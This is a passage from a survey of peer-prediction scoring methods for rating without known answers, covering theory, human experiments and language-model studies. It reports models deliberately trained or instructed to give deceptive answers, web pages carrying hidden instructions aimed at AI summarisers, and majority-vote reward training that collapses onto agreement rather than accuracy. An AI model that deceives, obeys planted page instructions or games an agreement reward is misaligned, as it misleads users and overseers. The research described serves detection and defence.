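Some evidence is a measurement or an overall impression of quality rather than a probability. Miller and colleagues' score can handle such reports in full, but only if the scorer knows the prior. Kong, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2020), in *Information Elicitation Mechanisms for Statistical Estimation*, look for scores that work without that knowledge. The aim in their setting is to estimate a normally distributed quality that raters observe with some noise.

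In the simplest version, the *metric mechanism*, raters report only their signals. It needs at least four raters and rewards a rater whose report is closer than a competitor's to a reference rater's report. This works if raters knew nothing about the quality beforehand, because a rater's own signal is then the best guess of anyone else's. Otherwise, raters move their reports toward the average. In the acceptability example, a rater with a signal of 0.8 expects a peer's signal to be (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, so their best report is 0.6.

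Kong and colleagues prove that this can't be fixed if the scorer doesn't know the prior and asks only for signals on a single item. Suppose, for example, that quality and noise have the same variance. One rater expected a quality of 0 and saw 1, while another expected 1 and saw 0. Both now expect a peer to see 0.5, with the same uncertainty. They have identical beliefs about everything that could affect their pay, so no payment rule can make 1 the single best report for the first and 0 for the second.

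The other two methods therefore use forecasts. In the *proxy Bayesian Truth Serum*, half of the raters report their signals and the other half report the signal they expect from a peer. This method needs a very large number of raters. The *disagreement mechanism* needs only six for a one-dimensional signal, but each must report both their own signal and their forecast of a peer's. It rewards accurate forecasts and uses two reference raters to work out how forecasts depend on signals.

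Suppose, in the acceptability example, that one reference rater has a signal of 0.2 and forecasts 0.4, and the other has a signal of 0.5 and forecasts 0.5. The line through these two points implies a forecast of 0.6 for a signal of 0.8. A rater with a signal of 0.8 who forecasts 0.6 but claims a signal of 0.9 is off the line and is penalized. Raters can avoid this penalty by admitting to a degree of dishonesty, which carries a small penalty of its own. This option helps rule out equilibria in which everyone ignores their signal. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and no equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

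The method needs very exact forecasts. If the reference raters have signals of 0.50 and 0.53, and the second rater forecasts 0.52 instead of 0.51, the slope of the line doubles. The method also requires raters to share a prior and have equally good evidence.

Radanovic and Faltings's earlier method (2014) divides the possible signals into cells and asks raters for a forecast over all the cells. Kong and colleagues object that small cells make the forecast impractically long, while large ones lose much of the information. The scorer also has to know something about the prior to choose a sensible cell size.

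In *Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms* (Richardson and Faltings, 2023), raters submit a number, and the scorer divides the range into bins whose position is random. A rater earns a reward if the peer's number falls into the same bin, and the reward is larger if that bin was unlikely beforehand. With fixed bins, every number in the right bin would earn the same reward, but averaged over many random positions, the reward can single out the exact number.

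The scorer has to publish a prior, and the guarantee covers only raters who share it. Their beliefs must also update so that the average chance of a match rises most, relative to the prior, at the value they observed. Richardson and Faltings consider this a broad class of beliefs, but it excludes both main examples here. In the acceptability example, evidence above 0.5 raises the chance of high signals most, so a rater who observes 0.6 does best to report 1. In the Gaussian model with narrow bins, the best report is the signal divided by ρ, which is twice the signal when quality and noise contribute equally.

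### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use later forecasts in place of the truth. Raters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market ends with some fixed probability. The last few raters get a flat payment. Everyone else earns

[z · ln r + (1 − z) · ln(1 − r)] − [z · ln r′ + (1 − z) · ln(1 − r′)],

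where r is the rater's forecast, r′ is the one before it and z is the final one. So raters earn money by moving the forecast closer to where it ends up. If nobody reveals any information, the forecast never moves and everyone earns zero.

The final rater must have seen much more than the rater being scored. Suppose a rater whose estimate is 0.8 in the acceptability example knew that z would come from a single peer who hadn't seen their report. The rater would expect z to average 0.6, so they would do best to report 0.6. If the peer had seen the report and trusted it, the rater could gain by exaggerating. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8 would raise the average of the first bracket from −0.50 to −0.26, because the peer would raise their own forecast in response. Both incentives to misreport weaken when many independent raters report in between, because the final forecast is then close to the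 truth whatever any one rater reported.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough raters separate each scored rater from the final one. The scorer doesn't need to know the prior, but the raters must share one, and their signals must be independent given the truth. The method needs only one item and produces a pooled probability, to which the designer can apply any threshold. But each item needs a long line of raters, so the method suits a few important questions better than routine rating. The random ending also matters, because raters who knew they were among the last few would have no financial reason to think about the question.

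### Paying for mutual information

All the yes-or-no scores have trouble with graded evidence because raters can choose which part of it to report. Scores based on mutual information remove this choice. The mutual information of two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = average of ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))].

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if the two are unrelated, and processing either one on its own can't increase it. So if a rater's average pay equals the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, the rater can't earn more on average than by submitting the whole signal.

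In the acceptability example, the mutual information between two raters' reports is 0.060 if they report their exact signals, 0.032 if they report only whether the signal is above 0.5, and 0.012 if the threshold is 0.8. A rater who follows the designer's threshold on a yes-or-no form therefore gives up most of the possible pay. An honest rater earns the full 0.060 when the form accepts the exact signal.

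The difficulty is that the scorer doesn't know the probabilities in the formula. Richardson and Faltings note that earlier methods assumed the distribution belonged to a known family. Schoenebeck and Yu's variational approach, published in 2021, instead learns a function K(x, y) that scores a pair of reports. For the measure above, the payment is

K(x, y) − exp(K(x′, y′) − 1),

where x and y are reports on the same item, and x′ and y′ are reports on two different items. As with Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, the first part rewards a relation between reports and the second part removes what chance would produce.

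Whatever function the scorer uses, the average payment can't exceed the mutual information between the reports. It reaches that limit if

K(x, y) = 1 + ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))].

With this ideal function, the score gives raters the same incentives as Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score for full reports, but the scorer can learn the probabilities from data instead of assuming them.

This limit holds even if the learned function K is imperfect. If honest raters earn on average ε less than the true mutual information between their signals, no strategies can beat honesty by more than ε, because none can earn more than that mutual information. The scorer can make ε small by learning K from many items, as long as they are separate from the items it scores.

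But even a small ε can matter near the threshold. A rater at 0.79 who reports 0.81 loses only about 0.0003 points under the ideal function, so an ε of 0.001 doesn't rule out this misreport. Suppose the scorer underestimates by a tenth how strongly two raters' signals are related. A rater at 0.8 then does best to report 0.83, and a designer who passes every report above 0.8 will in effect pass items from 0.77 upward. This shift is much smaller than the one from 0.8 to 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score.

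Fuller reports don't solve the problem of superficial features such as length or formatting. Mutual information counts everything that raters have in common, so if they can write about these features, the scorer will learn to reward that too.

### Comparing the methods

The last column assumes that the designer wants a threshold of 0.8 in the acceptability example.

| Method | What a rater reports | What the scorer must know or estimate | Items and raters needed | Does honesty pay at 0.8? |
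|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report mapping | One of several grades | The score matrix | Three items, two raters | It ties with other reports |
| Surrogate scoring | A probability, or a verdict | The substitute's error rates, and whether most items are acceptable | Many items, three raters on each | Yes, apart from estimation error |
| Metric mechanism | A number | Nothing, but raters must have no prior knowledge | One item, four raters | No, raters report 0.6 |
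| Proxy Bayesian Truth Serum | A number or a forecast | Nothing, but raters must share a prior | One item, very many raters | Yes |
| Disagreement mechanism | A number and a forecast | Nothing, but raters must share a prior | One item, six raters | Yes, if forecasts are exact |
| Radanovic and Faltings (2014) | A number and a forecast over all cells | A sensible cell size | One item, a small group | Depends on the cells |
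| Peer neighbourhoods | A number | The raters' prior | One item, two raters | No, raters report 1 |
| Self-resolving market | A probability, after seeing earlier ones | Nothing, but raters must share a prior | One item, a long line of raters | Yes, with enough raters |
| Mutual information | The whole signal | How reports are related | Many items, two raters | Yes, apart from estimation error |

An AI judge that can output probabilities makes surrogate scoring and mutual-information scores much easier to use. Shnayder and colleagues preferred methods that require only signals, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome. A model can attach a probability to each of 10,000 verdicts with little extra computation, which also provides the data both scoring methods need. Self-resolving markets become more practical because a developer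 can show a judge the earlier forecasts and ask for a new one. Report mapping benefits least because it needs only grades.

But many copies of one model are not many independent raters. If three judges always give the same verdict, the three frequencies in surrogate scoring are equal, and the method will estimate that the judges never make mistakes. A market of such judges would settle on whatever error they share and reward them for reaching it early.

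## Tests on people and on language models

The proofs describe raters who understand the score, share a prior and care only about pay. Experiments can show what actual people and models do. (The figures for the acceptability example, the small numerical illustrations and the comparison of reward training with best-response dynamics are again original calculations.)

### The Halloween game

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction method. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a Halloween game in which a few children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives one candy, which is M&M's with probability 20% at type A and 70% at type B, and gummy bears otherwise. A clown then asks every child which candy they got and pays them according to the claims.

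The same players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each earned a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average reward. The game fits the binary-signal model exactly, since players observe one of two candies, report one of two candies and know all the probabilities. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games under five kinds of payment:

| Payment | Players and rounds | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | What happened |
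|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one peer, with M&M's paying more | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, 5% with everyone honest |
| Match one peer, with equal pay | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
| Three peers, identical claims not an equilibrium | 4 players, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
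| Three peers, identical claims poorly paid | 4 players, 30 rounds | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Flat pay | 1 player, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first payment, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. About a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to that claim.

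The second payment is output agreement. Honesty is an equilibrium here, because a player with gummy bears assigns a 66% probability to the peer having the same candy, and a player with M&M's assigns 59%. The two constant claims pay the same, so Gao and colleagues hoped that players would find it hard to settle on one. But gummy bears are slightly more common, at 55%, and almost all the players who gave up honesty switched to claiming gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said that they had done this deliberately. Output agreement moved people toward the more common answer, as the theory for graded evidence also predicts. Because a signal with two values leaves no doubtful cases, the players made this shift by ignoring their signal altogether.

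The payments with three peers use Jurca and Faltings' method for discouraging constant answers. The method did discourage them, but it didn't make people honest. Under the third payment, more than half of the players ended up close to choosing at random. Under the fourth, 16% were honest throughout, while 26% ended up always claiming M&M's, even though each player would earn only 15 cents if the whole group did so. Both payment tables list a different reward for each number of peers who claim M&M's, and players may not have seen which claim was best.

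The high rate of honesty under flat pay is harder to interpret. Lehmann points out that the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate, and that honesty took no effort because they only had to repeat what they had seen. Players on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they differed from the other players in more than payment. The instructions also presented false claims as perfectly acceptable, which real rating guidelines do not. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty is about as easy as strategic play, and may be better suited to tasks where honesty is much harder.

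### Better results in later experiments

In a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, people gave better answers when they were scored by comparison with others. The 1,284 participants each made ten forecasts. Some received flat pay, some were scored against the true outcome, and some were told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", forecasters with a strong record. The last group was significantly more accurate than the group on flat pay. It was less accurate than the group scored against the true outcome, but not significantly so, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

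Here participants reported numbers, so they didn't have to turn their evidence into a verdict. They also had a reference group that they could expect to be close to the truth and could not collude with. Lehmann notes that the result might differ if two ordinary groups predicted each other, which is how the method was designed to work.

Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum tell participants that honesty will earn them the most, but not how the score works, so they test the effect of that statement rather than of the score. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments from 2013, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among people who were first told that honesty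 would earn them the most. In a 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, the statement helped less. Support for a donation was 81% in a hypothetical vote, 66% in a hypothetical vote with the statement, and 40% in a real vote.

Such effects would be the same if the researchers paid no truth-serum score, so they don't show that the score itself encourages honesty. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the statement and only showed people their scores after each question. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. But when Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for some results, adding live scores to the statement made little difference. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using these methods in practice.

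None of these experiments asked people to apply an announced threshold to graded evidence, although people clearly have such evidence. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, asked 376 people how likely each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was to be true. Half of the claims were true. A single rating was on the right side of 50% about 62% of the time. Converting each rating to a yes or no at 50% and taking a majority vote of ten people gave an accuracy close to 70%, while averaging the ten original ratings gave about 73%. With 50 or more people per claim, averaging the log odds gave 77%, and correcting for each person's bias and overconfidence gave 82%. That correction had to be learned from 600 claims with known answers.

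The study shows that a cut at 50% discards useful information even when nobody has a reason to move the cut. It provides no evidence about peer payments, because the participants earned only imaginary coins for accuracy.

### Scoring free text by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested their log-probability score on free-text answers. Several participant models answer the same question, and an answer earns points when it helps an expert model predict another participant's exact text. An answer that doubles the probability the expert gives that text earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The scorer averages the results over every pair of participants and every expert.

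The expert can be a very small model, because it only has to predict text and doesn't need to know the right answer. The algorithm also computes a score for the expert's forecasts. This score could serve as a training reward if the expert might be dishonest, but the experiments didn't use it.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They tried to repair it without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and a model with 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers made 120,000 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using the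 same small model as an ordinary judge worked less well, as did using a judge with 7 billion parameters.

Other tests used the score only to compare models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, larger Llama models tended to score higher, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. Across subjects, average score and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

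An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. The peer score still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so the witness's honesty matters more than it would to a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone.

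Weak experts do not always have this advantage. In a test with many pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters scoring participants with 1.5 billion.

The score is also a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion. For an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes-or-no variable are low for statistical reasons, but that can't explain why some are negative. The answers ran to 300–1,000 words, and most of the score came from the reasoning, not the conclusion. Two answers with similar explanations can therefore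 score highly even if both conclusions are wrong.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. In the test with the smaller expert, a deceptive participant would on the whole have scored higher by switching to honesty, whatever the others did. The theorem is about this kind of comparison between one participant's options, but a developer who ranks models needs honest answers to score higher than deceptive ones in the same run.

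### Verdicts on claims and answers

Several newer methods for judging without known correct answers use the binary-signal model. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* assumes that each judge privately sees an answer as correct or incorrect. In its experiments, three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, assessed answers to multiple-choice questions. Without retraining the judges, the method adjusted their probabilities of saying "correct" over ten rounds to increase their determinant scores, which measure how closely judges' verdicts are related over a batch.

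On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the judges' majority vote rose from 51% to 71% accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it rose from 71% to 87%. But the best single judge had already reached 63% and 83%, so the improved vote beat that judge by 8 and 4 points. Weak judges improved the most, with one going from 57% to 86% on ARC-Challenge.

The formula may explain why. If two judges tend to agree on half of a batch, each can score higher on the remaining half by saying "correct" more often about answers that the other judge passes more often than average. The judges thus learn from one another's verdicts, which helps if those verdicts are right and spreads errors if they are wrong. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this process, because it assumes a judge applies one rule to every item, while the updates can change each verdict separately. The proof that the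 process converges on honesty also assumes the judges start near honesty and stay there.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply a similar idea to web pages. Suppose three pages warn of a storm in Paris, while two advertise an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions for AI summarisers. Their system breaks a draft summary into separate claims and records whether each page supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. It scores the pages with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula and leaves low-scoring pages out of the final summary. A page never influences the claims it is scored on. In experiments on search-style tasks, this system made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than majority-style methods did.

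Authors are rewarded with a place in the summary. The proof assumes that an author who makes an effort learns a binary signal about each claim, but if the evidence is graded, the score can penalise caution. Suppose half of the claims are true and authors' evidence is as strong as in the acceptability example. An author who uses a cutoff of 0.5 to take a position on every claim is right 75% of the time and earns 0.125 points per claim against similar peers. An author who speaks only when at least 80% sure that a claim is true or false is right 90% of the time but earns 0.08 points per claim. Jiang and colleagues treat silence as a fixed feature of a page, so their theorem doesn't compare these two authors.

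Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, reward raters who agree with the majority and penalise the rest. They calculate which ratios of reward to penalty make it worthwhile for raters to report their signals. Their reference setting works when two of five raters ignore their signals and signals are wrong 15% of the time, but no ratio works when five of eleven raters ignore their signals and the error rate is 45%. They check their formulas numerically but don't test any raters.

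A rater in this model can only report the signal or give the answer that seemed more likely beforehand, so the model doesn't allow a rater's threshold to shift gradually. With graded evidence, the method has the same problem as output agreement. At a threshold of 0.8 in the acceptability example, raters pass only 36% of acceptable items, so the majority of a large group will reject nearly every item, and a rater who wants to be in the majority should report L.

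Sorting the studies by their theory gives the following picture:

| Study | Private evidence in the theory | What raters submit | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One of two candies | One of two candies | Pay |
| *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* | Correct or incorrect | Correct or incorrect | Adjusting the judges |
| Jiang and colleagues | True or false | Support, contradict or silence | A place in the summary |
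| Chen and Golab | True or false | True or false | Pay |
| Qiu and colleagues | One answer from a finite set | Free text | Comparing and training models |
| Stinson and colleagues | No theory of payment | A probability | Combining judgments |

Qiu and colleagues' theory is also discrete, though this matters little when the answers are free text. None of the studies pays raters under a theory that treats the evidence as a real number and the report as yes or no.

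### Measuring raters and rewarding them

When a developer uses a peer score only to compare raters, and the score never influences their answers, incentives don't matter. The comparison works only if better raters get higher scores. A proof that raters score best by reporting honestly is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) found that, in peer assessment, most general-purpose peer-prediction scores measured the quality of graders' work poorly compared with simple baselines. Some measured it better when combined with a statistical model of how grades arise, and these versions were also harder to manipulate.

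Graded evidence biases the scores even if no rater is trying to earn more. Suppose all the human raters in the acceptability example follow the threshold of 0.8, and a developer scores two AI judges against them by Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula. One judge examines every item and applies the same threshold. The other flips a coin on a third of the items and applies a threshold of 0.5 to the rest. The first judge gets 0.051 points per item and the second gets 0.053, so the developer would pick the worse judge.

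Zhang and colleagues' method is mainly a way to measure whether crowd workers copy from a chatbot. Its score needs only the workers' labels and the chatbot's own, so it can be used on multiple-choice labels, which contain almost no text for detectors of AI-written text to analyze. They proved that the method works under a theoretical model in which workers may collude through a chatbot, and found that it robustly detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data.

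A simplified example shows how correcting for the chatbot's labels helps. Suppose half the items are acceptable, and honest workers and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, two workers who both copy the chatbot earn 0.50 points per item, while two honest workers earn 0.18. If the scorer measures chance agreement only among items to which the chatbot gave the same label, the copiers earn nothing and the honest workers earn 0.12.

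If workers lose pay because of the score, the score also becomes an incentive. They could then copy from a chatbot whose labels the scorer doesn't have, which would work to the extent that its answers differ from those of the known chatbots. Honest workers with graded evidence would also have a reason to move their thresholds. With two types of item, taking the chatbot's label into account leaves the best cutoff at the base rate.

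Qiu and colleagues' results with the 405-billion-parameter model are also measurements. The researchers note that, from the theory alone, one would expect the score to work only for models trained on it, yet it also worked to some extent for ordinary models. The theorem doesn't explain this useful empirical finding.

### Reward training and the drift of thresholds

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries several answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a higher reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a model's most common answer to a problem as the label and rewards the answers that match it, which is output agreement among copies of the same model.

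Such training can work for a while and then fail. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on 1,024 problems with this majority-vote reward. Only models specialised in mathematics kept improving. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, improved on science questions at first. After about 500 training steps it collapsed, converging on a single output that maximised agreement, which resembles an uninformative equilibrium.

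Agreement can be misleading even before a full collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics by majority vote, its answers came to agree with each other much faster than those of a model trained on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Using several judges may not help either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated each solution. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while true accuracy fell.

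How closely does this resemble the best-response dynamics of Frongillo and colleagues? In their model, the threshold moves toward the current best reply, at a rate equal to the distance between the two. Reward training takes small steps in the direction that increases the reward. For a judge trained on output agreement with others that use the threshold τ, its own threshold would move at a rate proportional to

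f(τ) · (2G(τ) − 1).

For Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, the rate would be proportional to

2f(τ) · (G(τ) − F(τ)).

If a higher signal always makes the peer less likely to report L, both kinds of dynamics have the same informative equilibria, move in the same direction and differ only in speed. The factor f(τ) is the density of items near the threshold, so training slows down when few items remain there. In the Gaussian model, a judge being trained would approach "always report L" more and more slowly, while best-response dynamics would speed up.

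Rahman and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that also concentrates learning on doubtful items. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. If a judge gives the same verdict every time, all the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that item.

But training a model on its own majority vote differs from peer prediction because all the copies see the same evidence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward makes a model's most likely answer to a question ever more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a judge passes one item 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If training on each item affected only that item, these rates would become 100% and 0%, and the border between passing and rejecting would stay where it was. The border would move only if training on one item also changed the verdicts on others, which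 is quite possible because the same weights produce all the verdicts. That would also help explain how a model ends up giving every item the same output. Peers with different evidence would move the border even without this effect.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Like raters who follow the instructions regardless of pay, a strong enough penalty can hold the threshold in place. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, such as a "teacher" copy of the model that updates slowly and an alarm that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. A slow teacher would slow the drift without changing the model's equilibria.

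The repair of the deceptive Llama model provides little evidence about drift, because Qiu and colleagues scored all 120,000 pairs before training. The peers' answers didn't change as the model learned, so the training was at most one step toward a best reply. Drift could appear only if the researchers scored the trained models against one another and repeated the process.

There is also evidence that training on majority votes can work nearly as well as training on true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the reason in whole batches of questions rather than single ones. In its account, errors in the reward largely cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions, but not if they share a component. A moving threshold is a less favourable case, because the reward would push the verdicts on all the doubtful items the same way.

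### An experiment on the threshold itself

No published experiment appears to test directly whether people's or models' thresholds drift under peer-prediction scores. The Halloween game had no threshold, and the studies of reward training measure accuracy and agreement rather than the threshold between two verdicts.

A modified Halloween game could fill the gap. Instead of a candy, each player would receive a number drawn as in the acceptability example, which is the player's own probability that an item is acceptable. The instructions would ask everyone to report H above 0.65. Different groups would play under different payments, worth a dollar per point:

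| Payment | A player's best threshold if the others use 0.65 | Gain per item from switching to it | Where the group should end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | No preference | None | No predicted change |
| Output agreement | 0.83 | 1.5 cents | Everyone reports L |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's score | 0.50 | 1.0 cent | 0.50 |
| One-peer payment table repaired for 0.65 | 0.65 | None | Small errors grow in either direction |
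| Payment based on the truth | 0.65 | None | 0.65 |

A threshold of 0.65 is useful because the theory predicts drift in opposite directions under two of the payments. Players under output agreement should begin to reject items between 0.65 and 0.83, which are 18% of all items. Players under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score should begin to pass items between 0.50 and 0.65, which are 15%. For each round, the researchers would estimate the signal at which players report H half the time. Carelessness would cause mistakes on both sides of the threshold, so the researchers couldn't easily confuse it with the predicted drift.

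The gains are small compared with the luck in a single item, so players should judge many items per round and see how often the others reported H, as Frongillo and colleagues assume. Comparing groups that see this summary with groups that don't would also help, since much of the predicted drift depends on players noticing what others do.

A second version could use real questions, such as the 1,200 claims from Stinson and colleagues. Participants would state their probabilities in one session and give yes-or-no verdicts in another, so that their first answers wouldn't determine their second. Because people are often overconfident, the researchers would have to estimate what each person's stated probabilities mean before predicting where the threshold should go.

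The same design would work for AI judges, with the score as the training reward. The researchers could keep the peers fixed in one condition and train them along with the judge in another. Under output agreement, the judge's threshold should rise from 0.65 to 0.83 and stop there if the peers are fixed, but if they train together, their thresholds should keep rising until they reject everything. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, the threshold should settle at 0.50 in both conditions.
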